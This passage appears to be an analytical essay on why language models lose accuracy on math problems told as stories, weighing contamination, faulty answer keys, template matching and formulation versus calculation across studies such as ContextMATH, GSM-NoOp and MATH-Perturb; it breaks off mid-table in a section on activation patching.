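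By this test, a loss is significant only if the model loses at least six of the 30 problems, or 20 points. Among the 15 proprietary models, only 10 of the 30 comparisons between originals and plain stories show a loss that large. So we can learn almost nothing about GPT-5 from its fall from 90.0% to 83.3%, and rankings of the proprietary models by their losses are not very reliable.

The average loss is much more certain, and chance can't plausibly explain it. Cao and colleagues tested 61 models, and almost all of them lost accuracy. Each open model attempted every problem 16 times, giving 480 answers per AIME set, which removes most of the luck in individual attempts. Including two more sets of plain stories for AIME 2024 also barely changed the average loss across the 15 proprietary models, which was 11.6 points on the first set and 11.9 points over all three.

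As in GSM-Symbolic, however, agreement among the models is limited evidence, because all 61 were tested on the same stories and many are closely related, trained from the same Qwen base models or on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Sixteen attempts per story don't correct for a faulty story, because all 16 are marked unfairly. Four faulty stories in a set of 30 would be enough to cause a 13-point loss in every model that could solve the originals. The three sets of stories were written independently, but by the same procedure and from the same 30 problems, so a systematic weakness in the procedure would appear in all three.

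The limit on answer length also differed between models. It was usually 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5 had about half of that, and Qwen-max and QwQ-plus about a quarter. If a model uses more tokens on stories than on the original problems, a tight limit will cut off more of its answers to stories. QwQ-plus lost 30 points on the plain 2024 stories, more than any other proprietary model, while its open relative QwQ-32B, with the full limit, lost 22. The two models aren't identical, so the shorter limit is only a possible explanation for the difference.

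### How contamination can pass for a cost of storytelling

Suppose a model can solve 21 of 30 contest problems in any form and has memorised the published answers to four of the others. It scores 25 (83%) on the originals. When the problems are rewritten as stories, it can no longer match those four to their answers, and it scores 21 (70%). Its score falls by 13 percentage points even though it has no trouble reading stories.

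Researchers usually detect memorization by testing models on newly written problems. GSM1k, which Mirzadeh and colleagues describe as matching GSM8K in style and complexity, consists of new problems that its developers kept private. A model that does well on GSM8K but clearly worse on GSM1k has probably learned something specific to the public problems. If it does equally well on both, memorization is unlikely to explain its GSM8K score. The 20 new school problems that Strohmaier and colleagues wrote provide a smaller test of the same kind, and o3 solved all of them.

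Release dates allow a similar check for ContextMATH. In January 2025, a month before the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's solutions. These models can't have trained on the 2025 problems unless near copies were already online. If memory of the originals caused the loss, the models should have lost much less on the 2025 stories than on the 2024 ones. Cao and colleagues found that the models lost an average of 14 points on the plain 2024 stories and 16 on the plain 2025 stories.

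This is fairly strong evidence against contamination as the main cause, at least for those six. Qwen3-32B's results also suggest this, since it lost least on MATH-500, whose problems have been public the longest, and most on AIME 2025. This evidence is weaker, because the newer sets are also harder and a model that can solve a problem doesn't have to rely on memorization. Contamination could still inflate the losses of particular models, especially those released well after the contests.

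### Faulty stories and wrong answers

Wrong answer keys are a known problem in mathematical benchmarks. GSM8K has a corrected edition, GSM8K-Platinum, and Zhang and colleagues found that about half the problems in two optimisation benchmarks needed repair. An error in the key does little to distort a comparison if it affects both versions of a problem equally. But in ContextMATH, each story keeps the answer to the original problem. If the rewriting changes the mathematics, that answer becomes wrong only for the story, and a model that solves the story correctly is marked wrong.

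This happened in the story about the two platforms, where DeepSeek-R1 took "long" to mean the same direction on both and got about 60.5 metres, while the answer key gives 104. GPT-5, which Cao and colleagues used to classify errors, attributed this to R1's incorrect mathematical interpretation. The story about drones has a similar flaw in its use of the word "below".

In a third example, the story says the time for one rotation of a gear is adjustable and then adds that it "must not exceed six rotations per minute". A time can't exceed a number of rotations per minute, so the reader has to guess that "it" means the speed, which makes each rotation last at least 10 seconds. R1 missed this, and Cao and colleagues present the case as a typical formulation error. That is partly fair, since most people would work out the intended meaning, but a model that misreads a badly written sentence hasn't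 necessarily failed at mathematical formulation.

Three examples can't show how common such flaws are, but the MATH-500 results give a hint. Four strong open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B, its descendant AReaL-boba-2-32B, QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus) scored between 92.1% and 92.6% on the originals and between 82.7% and 83.1% on the stories. On the AIME sets, the same models' scores differed by up to 11 points.

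Cao and colleagues don't report GPT-5's score on the MATH-500 stories, but it can be calculated from other figures in their paper. GPT-5 formulated 90.5% of the stories correctly and solved 86.9% of those, or 78.6% of all the stories. Stories it had formulated correctly make up 94.5% of its correct answers, so it must have solved about 83% altogether. The same calculation reproduces its published scores on all four AIME story sets. GPT-5 is far better than the open models at contest problems, yet it scored no higher than they did on these stories, which are built from easier mathematics.

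We would expect a shared ceiling like this if a fixed group of stories were faulty, or if the marking rejected some correct answers. The originals seem to have their own ceiling near 93%, and the additional 10 points lost could come largely from stories where no careful reader would agree with the answer key. It's also possible that these stories are fair and all five models share a weakness. Someone would have to check the failed stories by hand to find out. Until then, the MATH-500 loss is weak evidence that strong models have trouble with stories, even though the set is large enough to rule out chance.

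Screening the stories with GPT-5 and Gemini may have favoured those models. GPT-5 lost little on plain stories, but the two Gemini models each lost about 27 points on the plain 2025 stories, the most of any proprietary models, so any advantage to Gemini was small.

Some models may also have answered earlier drafts of the stories. Cao and colleagues tested Gemini, Grok 3 and Copilot in June 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August. Any revision prompted by a GPT-5 failure must have come after the June runs, and they don't mention repeating those runs.

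Asking models to report faulty problems isn't a safe alternative to human review. In one GSM-Symbolic variant, 29 engineers and 15 artists attend a conference, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. That leaves 33 people, of whom 6 are artists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct subtracted incorrectly, got −1 artists, and concluded that the question contained an error.

### What a clean test would need

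The problems should be new, and their writers should keep them private until the testing is over. It would also help to write half of them as stories first and derive the abstract versions from those. Every story in ContextMATH is a machine's adaptation of an abstract problem that a contest committee wrote and polished, so the comparison partly measures the quality of the writing.

A third version of each problem would separate the effect of the story from the effect of the rewriting. The same language model that writes the story would rewrite the abstract problem at the same length, without adding a setting. If accuracy fell just as much on this version, the story wouldn't be the cause. All three versions should contain the same numbers in the same notation, so that none of them loses a hint such as 3⁶.

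People who haven't seen the original should then solve each story to create their own answer key. If their answers differ from the original's, the story should be fixed or removed. Models used for screening should not be included in the test, and the abstract versions should be screened in the same way as the stories.

Every model should get the same token limit and several attempts at each version. The analysis should give each problem its own baseline, as Długosz and colleagues did, and resample whole problems instead of single answers. The number of problems matters more than the number of attempts. If a model fails 16% of the problems only as stories and 3% only in abstract form, a test needs about 90 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point difference. If those shares are 8% and 3%, the test needs about 340 problems, more than ten times as many as one year of the AIME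 provides.

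## What happens when a problem looks familiar but its structure has changed?

ContextMATH changes a problem's wording but keeps its mathematics. Researchers have also done the reverse, making small edits that leave a problem looking familiar but change how to solve it or make it unsolvable. In the altered wage problem, for example, Weng earns $12 every 50 minutes instead of every hour. Models from 2024 and 2025 made many mistakes on problems like these, and there are two competing explanations for why.

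Two habits could explain why a model fails when a familiar problem's structure has changed. The first is template matching, in which the model matches the problem to a type it saw in training and reproduces the steps that usually solve that type. The second is treating the problem like an exam question, as if it has an answer and every detail is there for a reason. Either habit can lead a model to use a number it should ignore, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one caused it.

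### An irrelevant detail in a school problem

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-NoOp, from the 2024 GSM-Symbolic study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They added a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

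| Model | Accuracy without the added statement (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

These losses are far larger than those from changing names and numbers, and they can't be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, matches Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on this one, a loss of almost 66 percentage points, or 78% of its starting score. Like the rest of GSM-Symbolic, this test involves none of the three meanings of "formal".

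Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Whether an error supports this conclusion depends on the statement. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year because of inflation. The listed prices are current, so he should pay $291. o1-preview was clearly wrong to take off 10% and answer $261.90.

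Another problem is less clear. A customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donation. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. But an "if" clause normally affects the answer, so a careful reader could also leave them out.

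### Screening out ambiguous details

Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, didn't release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders can't count its ambiguous statements. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to rebuild the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, 945 of which were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant and passed only 117. Some of the rejected statements could easily change the answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

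On the unscreened questions, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. On the screened ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the small loss can't be due to newer models being better. This is good evidence that much of the original loss came from statements that a reasonable solver might take into account.

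Using a language model to screen the statements is a weakness. If language models share a tendency to treat certain irrelevant details as relevant, GPT-5.5 would reject the statements that mislead the others. It rejected a remark that some items had cost €12 each the month before, which is similar to the inflation detail that misled o1-preview. Opus also screened the statements and passed 36%, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. They agreed little, with a kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The losses were also indistinguishable from zero with Opus's selection, but people would be better judges of what a reader could reasonably take into account.

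### Which details distract a model

Several other recent studies suggest that the kind of irrelevant detail matters more than the amount. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models had to draw a conclusion from four linked rules mixed with irrelevant ones. Most did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus still answered every question correctly with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% when there were 64. However, these are logic problems, and an unneeded rule may be easier to ignore than a number in a story.

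Irrelevant material in a problem, known as a distractor, does more harm when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models were less accurate and reasoned at greater length when distractors were more similar to the question, whereas longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bangla, the most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to someone or something the question wasn't about. Models trained for reasoning lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained distractors, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set.

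If a question asks how many apples Rahim has, a sentence about Karim's apples is usually irrelevant and unambiguous, so errors on such problems are harder to defend as reasonable assumptions than the kiwi error. But the models named here are small, and some may have had trouble with the Bangla itself.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) tested models on artificial school problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant material, which affected both their choice of steps and their arithmetic. The models' assumptions about what is relevant don't explain the arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that further training would easily fix the weakness.

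### An edit that defeats the usual method

GSM-NoOp problems keep their original solutions, but *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes problems whose method of solution has changed. The researchers took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. One version changes a detail, often a number, but can still be solved by the same method. The other makes a similarly small edit, after which the original method no longer works. Most of the problems are abstract, so the study concerns the second meaning of "formal".

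| Model | Original (%) | Same method (%) | Original method fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models in the study did clearly worse when the original method no longer worked. Errors in the answer key are an unlikely cause, because a second person checked each answer and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed. But the edits were also meant to make the mathematics harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making the numbers too large to try every case. A model that had never seen the originals would also do worse on these versions, so the drop doesn't measure how often familiarity misled the models.

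The team read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to methods or assumptions memorized from the original problem. With samples this small, the true shares could be about 20% to 60% for o1-mini and 10% to 50% for Claude. o1-mini failed 60 of the hard versions, so if the 40% share holds for all of them, memorized methods or assumptions explain about 24 failures, or 9% of the full set.

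In one example, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit side by side is 10/120, or 1/12. In the new version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle. There are 10 choices for that seat and 2 ways to place the other two, out of 720 ways to seat the three, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the new version in half of 20 attempts. The team attributed 30% of the failures to answers of 1/12, which required the three to sit together but ignored the restriction on their order.

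In another case, the original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the new version asks for the smallest. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both 10 and 13 instead of just 10. All its failures in 20 attempts were of this kind. The prompt didn't ask for every solution, so the model may have carried that request over from the original, although math problems often ask for all solutions.

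These errors are strong evidence for template matching because the problems are well posed and their details matter. A solver who assumed the details mattered would pay attention to the order of the presenters. But the models seldom repeated an old answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. The models seem to reuse a method or an assumption more often than a memorized final answer.

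Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example. This helped nearly all of them when the same method still worked. When that method no longer worked, the example corrected 24% to 40% of the large proprietary models' earlier errors, but it also caused new errors on problems they had previously solved, so most of them gained less than 5 points. Some of the new errors must be due to chance, since a model like Claude can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another with the same prompt. Still, the experiment suggests that a familiar solution can mislead a model even when the solution contains useful mathematics.

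The study tested models available by early 2025. It predicted that using old methods would account for a larger share of errors as models improved, because mistakes from weak mathematics would become rarer. That is plausible, but the total number of errors could fall at the same time.

### When a necessary fact is missing

Problems without a solution test whether models assume that every question has an answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people check that the problems had become unsolvable. In one of the originals, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the solver must find how far he runs in a week. Without the 60 metres, the problem has no numerical answer.

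OpenAI's o1 declined to answer 55.7% of the incomplete problems, GPT-4o 46.9%, o3-mini 23.7% and DeepSeek-R1 16.5%. None of the four declined more than 1.4% of the intact problems, so they weren't refusing at random. A reply counted only if it identified the missing fact and then declined to answer or asked for more information. A model that stated an assumption and calculated from it got no credit, even though that can be a useful reply.

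R1 usually detected that something was wrong. GPT-4o checked R1's reasoning step by step and found doubts about solvability in 95.5% of responses, on average by the second step. R1 also used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 times on intact problems. It still answered most of the altered problems. Template matching doesn't explain this well, at least if it means that a model fails to detect that the problem has changed.

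Asked for the value of *a*, with no other information, R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. A student might reasonably assume that the question has an answer, but that assumption doesn't fully explain the response, because nothing makes 2 a reasonable guess. Training may explain it better. If every training problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, training never rewards the model for declining. Fan and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up this habit from another model's responses. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it declined fewer incomplete school problems and wrote much longer responses.

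The story itself doesn't seem to stop models from declining to answer. On 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), GPT-4o declined 70% of the time and R1 only 6%. R1 did worse on these formulas than on stories, while GPT-4o did better. Both did well when a story and its question obviously didn't match, such as when a story about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils "she" had. GPT-4o declined 96% of the time in these cases, and R1 84%.

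### Problems that need judgement or make no sense

Strohmaier and colleagues distinguished between noticing an oddity in a problem and acting on it. They marked a reply as "solved" if the model calculated with the numbers given, "noticed" if it remarked on the oddity but calculated anyway, "addressed" if it adapted the problem or made an assumption, and "declined" if it explained that no meaningful answer existed. In one "noticed" reply, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, called this unusual, and carried on.

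o3 "solved" 29% of the nonsensical problems without flagging anything wrong. In another 16%, it flagged the oddity but calculated an answer anyway. All five models declined about a third of the nonsensical problems, mostly those like the question about the captain's age, where the numbers are clearly irrelevant to the answer. They were less reliable when the flaw was subtle.

Nine of the 27 nonsensical problems were unintentional. They came from a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, a common benchmark of elementary word problems, and the researchers found the flaws only when they looked closely. SVAMP supplies a numerical answer to every problem, so a model loses marks if it declines to answer the flawed ones. The system prompt also encouraged calculation by telling the model that it was solving a mathematical word problem. Both the scoring and the prompt favor treating an odd question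 as merely badly written.

On problems that need real-world judgement, GPT-3.5-turbo took the setting into account 47% of the time, far less often than o3. Asked to predict sales of Christmas cards for the three months after December, o3 reasoned that people stop buying them after Christmas and put the total at about zero. A model that applied the usual calculation for sales would have given a much larger number. This is evidence against template matching, but it isn't very strong, because many of these problems have been in print since the 1990s and o3 may have learned how to answer them from published discussions.

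### What separates template matching from a reasonable assumption

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the explanations. In one, they put eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant statement, before each GSM-NoOp question. A model that copied the steps from these examples should have done well. Some models improved a lot, but others hardly changed. A solver who assumes that every detail matters might make more mistakes here, because the added statement is the only difference between the new problem and the examples.

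In the other experiment, the eight examples were different problems whose solutions correctly ignored an irrelevant statement. These should help a solver who had assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that every detail matters. But Llama-3-8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is evidence that the assumption did not cause these two models' errors, but both are small models from 2024 and may be poor at learning from examples. The screened questions, which GPT-4o answered almost as well as the originals, are better evidence about stronger models.

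The two explanations probably apply to different errors. The assumption that details matter accounts for much of GPT-4o's loss on GSM-NoOp, but it can't explain why Claude ignored the order of the presenters. Neither explains R1's answer of 2. A more direct experiment would give models the same problems with and without a warning that some details may be irrelevant and some facts may be missing. If the errors came from assumptions about the test, the warning should remove most of them without lowering accuracy on ordinary problems. It should make little difference to errors that come from applying an old method to a well-posed problem.

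## Which step fails: understanding the story, writing the mathematics or calculating?

A habit such as template matching may explain why a model goes wrong, but not at which step. Two studies that examined the steps separately seem to disagree. Cheng and colleagues tested 2024 models on school problems and found that calculation was the weakest step. Cao and colleagues tested 2025 models on contest problems told as stories and traced about 80% of the failures to formulation. The school study compares stories with bare symbols, while the contest study compares them with abstract problems. Neither study involves machine-checked proofs.

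### School problems with and without a chain of thought

Cheng and colleagues gave Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters four versions of each GSM8K problem. A model had to solve the whole problem, calculate the answer from a given expression, write the expression for the story, or write it for a story with letters in place of the numbers. The letters stop a model from reaching the answer by arithmetic, so this version tests only whether it can write the expression. GPT-4o-mini wrote the versions with letters, and a program put the original numbers back to check that each expression gave the known answer.

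When the models had to answer immediately, they made fewer mistakes writing expressions than calculating them. A chain of thought improved calculation far more than it improved writing expressions. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
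| Calculate a ready-made expression | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Write the expression, with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Write the expression, with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-32B's calculation score by 58.2 points, so the model can't have calculated more than 41.8% of the expressions correctly without one. Yet it correctly wrote 76.8% of the expressions that used letters. A low score on the whole problem is therefore weak evidence about whether this model can write the mathematics.

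The comparison does favour formulation, though, because banning a chain of thought restricts calculation much more. A model writes an expression piece by piece, and each new piece takes another pass through the network with the earlier pieces as input. But to give a number immediately, the model has to finish all the operations before it writes the first digit.

Results on SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, support the same conclusion. Even the small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, calculated well on it, often better than they wrote the mathematics. On GSM8K, the models probably lack the ability to carry out several operations in a row without writing anything down.

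Llama-3 8B still often failed at formulation, writing correct expressions with letters for only 45.7% of problems without a chain of thought and 56.7% with one. But these scores understate what it can do. A chain of thought raised its score on whole problems by 64.8 points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them that way. A model that solves a problem step by step can calculate an intermediate result and move on, whereas this test requires the entire solution in one formula. Using random letters instead of the usual x, y and z also lowered Llama-3 8B's score without a chain of thought slightly, from 45.7% to 41.0%.

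### What goes wrong in the contest stories

Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the AIME stories into formulation errors, calculation errors, logic errors and other problems, such as answers that broke off or repeated themselves. Formulation errors made up roughly 80% of each model's errors. Their example is the gear story, in which R1 failed to turn an upper limit on the gear's speed into a lower limit on the time for each rotation.

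GPT-5 classified a model's failure only if that model had solved the original problem. This is the right choice for finding out why stories lower accuracy, because it leaves out most of the problems whose mathematics is too hard for the model. The 80% is therefore the share of formulation errors among these failures, not among all failures. The samples are also small. R1's published scores imply that its share is based on between 29 and 41 failures.

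Cao and colleagues do not report any human check of GPT-5's labels. Ambiguous stories, such as the one about the two platforms, would raise the formulation share.

### Measuring formulation apart from the answer

Cao and colleagues also measured formulation directly. They prompted each model to strip away the narrative and write only the mathematical problem, without solving it. OpenAI's o1-mini then judged whether the result was equivalent to the original contest problem. Let F mean that the formulation is correct and R that the model's answer to the story is correct. They report three measures:

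- Formulation accuracy, P(F), is how often the model formulates a story correctly.
- Necessity, P(F | R), is how often the formulation is correct among the stories that the model solves.
- Sufficiency, P(R | F), is how often the model solves a story among those it formulates correctly.

| Model | Formulation accuracy (%) | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0 | 80.0 | 34.5 |
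| Qwen3-32B | 75.0 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 82.7 |

These are averages over the four sets of AIME stories and the MATH-500 stories. Qwen3-1.7B formulates most stories correctly but solves only about a third of those. From Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5, formulation accuracy rises by 19 points and sufficiency by 48, so the stronger models differ from the weaker ones mainly in how well they solve a problem after formulating it.

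Necessity ought to be close to 100%. A solver who has the wrong equations will almost never reach the right answer to an AIME problem, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. For GPT-5, the published percentages imply these counts on the 120 AIME stories:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formulation judged correct** | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| **Formulation judged wrong** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
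| **Total** | 93 | 27 | 120 |

GPT-5 correctly answered 15 of the 25 stories that it had formulated wrongly according to the measure. Luck can't explain that many right answers, so the measure must be very noisy.

Some of the noise arises because the formulation and the answer come from separate runs, so a model may catch a condition in one and miss it in the other. The judge, o1-mini, adds more noise. It agreed with people on just over 90% of the formulations by two Qwen3 models. If it wrongly rejected 10% of correct formulations, that alone would account for about 9 of GPT-5's 15.

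Noise also makes it hard to interpret a necessity of 85.6%. If formulation and answer were unrelated, necessity would equal formulation accuracy, which for GPT-5 is 81.4%. The evidence for a link is the difference of about 4 points, and part of that could arise because hard problems are harder both to formulate and to solve. The difference is larger for most of the smaller models, such as 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B. But for Qwen3-32B on the plain 2024 stories, necessity is 80.5% and formulation accuracy is 84.2%, so correct answers went with correct formulations slightly less often than expected by chance. These numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often the lack of a correct formulation causes failure, even though a model needs one to solve a problem reliably.

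GPT-5's share of formulation errors is also far below 80%. Only 10 of its 27 wrong answers (37%) had a formulation judged wrong. The rule that excludes problems a model can't solve in their original form explains some of the gap. GPT-5 failed six originals, which have 12 story versions between them. Even if it formulated all 12 correctly and still answered them wrong, removing them would leave 10 formulation errors among 15 wrong answers, or 67%. The true share after the exclusion is probably lower.

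A comparison with the original problems also suggests that wrong formulations cause only part of the loss on stories. If they caused all of it, and the measure were accurate, models should do about as well on stories they formulate correctly as on the originals. Averaged over GPT-5 and the Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the two AIME years was 70% for the originals, 55% for plain stories, and 60% for correctly formulated plain stories. Counting only the correctly formulated stories therefore closes just 5 points of the 15-point gap.

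One possible reason is that a model formulates a problem more carefully when it doesn't also have to solve it. The story may also interfere later, for example if the model keeps returning to the energy system and its components in the middle of a counting argument. Or formulation may have a much larger effect than the noisy measure shows. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

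### Why the two studies point to different steps

The two studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | School arithmetic, one to eight steps | Mostly contest problems |
| **Stories** | Short, with familiar settings | 133 to 176 words on average |
| **Models in the main finding** | Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, from 2024 | R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, from 2025 |
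| **Chain of thought** | None, or at most 512 tokens | Usually up to 32,768 tokens |
| **Weakest step** | Calculation, when the model must answer at once | Formulation |

Whether the model uses a chain of thought probably explains most of the disagreement. Calculation is the weak step on GSM8K only when the model can't write out its work. With a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B calculated at least 64.8% of the expressions correctly, compared with 56.7% for formulation with letters, so formulation became this model's weaker step even in the school study. R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B reason at length before they answer. They seldom make arithmetic mistakes, so formulation accounts for a larger share of their errors even if they are no worse at it than other models.

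The difficulty of the problems matters too. Qwen3-4B formulated 84.8% of the MATH-500 stories correctly, 64.6% of the AIME 2024 stories and 47.1% of the AIME 2025 stories. Cao and colleagues attribute the contrast with the school study to the complexity of the narratives, but they don't discuss the chain of thought.

Nobody has varied difficulty, story length and chain of thought one at a time while measuring both steps. Taking the formulation and the answer from the same attempt would also help. *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* partly does this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to write equations for GSM8K problems. A program evaluates the model's equation, and the study scores the model's own arithmetic separately. On contest stories, researchers could replace a wrong formulation with the correct one partway through an attempt and see whether the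 model then solves the problem.

Neither study separates understanding a story from writing the mathematics. R1 might have misunderstood which side of the platform lay on the track, or it might have understood the layout but assigned the wrong number to that side. Either error produces the same wrong equation. Questions that need no mathematics, such as which corners touch the track, could show which error occurred.

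### Small models on stories and equations

*Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems* (Calais, Franco and colleagues, 2025) compared word problems with equations that already represent them. It used 40 problems from GSM8K and 40 from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance examination. GPT-4 wrote each problem as a short program for SymPy, a tool for symbolic mathematics, then turned the program into a request to solve an equation. The researchers ran the programs to check the answers and reviewed them by hand.

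In one ENEM problem, a booklet holds nine subway tickets of one colour. Two blue booklets and one red one together cost R$32.40, and the difference in price between a blue ticket and a red one is five cents more than the price of a red ticket. The question is how much a red booklet costs. In the equation version, the model must find 9r from 18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05. Substituting b = 2r + 0.05 gives 45r = 31.50, so a red ticket costs R$0.70 and a booklet R$6.30. The equation version removes the story, and with it the choice of unknowns and the need to notice that each booklet has nine tickets.

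The team tested 35 models, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. On average, the models solved 70.5% of the GSM8K problems when they were written as equations and 52.0% when they were written as stories. For ENEM, the figures were 54.5% and 26.6%. These drops of 18.5 and 27.9 points are much larger than the 13-point drop on plain contest stories, but the models tested here are also much weaker.

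Calais and colleagues conclude that small models struggle significantly more to interpret the text than to solve equations, and they report in the abstract that accuracy falls by a factor of 2 to 7. But on average it fell by a factor of only 2.0 on ENEM and 1.4 on GSM8K, so the larger factors must apply to particular questions or models.

Solving a story problem requires both formulating the equations and solving them, so a model can score lower on stories than on equations even if formulation is not the harder step. If errors in the two steps are independent, dividing the story score by the equation score gives a rough success rate for formulation. That rate is 49% on ENEM and 74% on GSM8K, close to the 54.5% and 70.5% for solving the equations. By this estimate, the two steps are about equally difficult for these models.

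A chain of thought with two worked examples helped more with the ENEM equations than with the stories. This agrees with the finding on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 that written reasoning mainly improves calculation.

Calais and colleagues also used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions on which the same models tend to do well. They found two groups, which largely matched the stories and the equations. Some models were strong on equations and weak on stories, and a smaller number were strong on both. If a single general ability determined all the scores, there should have been one group. This is moderate evidence that formulation and equation solving are partly separate skills in small models, but it is limited because the test had only 80 problems and many of the models were related.

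### What happens inside a model

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside models for signs that formulation and calculation happen in separate stages. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B). At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the next word, so when the model answers a problem immediately, everything it needs for the answer has to reach that position.

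The researchers wrote pairs of short stories that differ in the operation but contain the same numbers. In one, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which leads to 5 + 3 = 8. In the other, the person eats 3, which leads to 5 − 3 = 2. They then used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the buying story and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the eating story and record how strongly it favours 2 over 8.
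3. Run the eating story again, but replace the hidden state at the last position in one layer with the saved one from the buying story. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards 8, and repeat for every layer.

To measure the movement, they take the model's score for 8 minus its score for 2, which they call the logit difference, or LD:

effect = (LD after patching − LD for eating) / (LD for buying − LD for eating)

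An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer to the buying story. If, for example, the difference is 6 for the buying story, −4 for the eating story and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 0.5.

In Llama-3 8B, patching for the operation begins to have an effect around layer 13. The researchers also measured how strongly the hidden state at each layer pointed to words such as "plus" or to the answer. Both methods gave the same order. Information about the operation reaches the last position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers follow around layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at layer 18.

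A stronger test uses two stories that differ in both the operation and the numbers. The researchers save the hidden states from a story that leads to 5 + 3 = 8 and insert them into the run for a story that leads to 11 − 7 = 4.

| Layer replaced | What the inserted state contains | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
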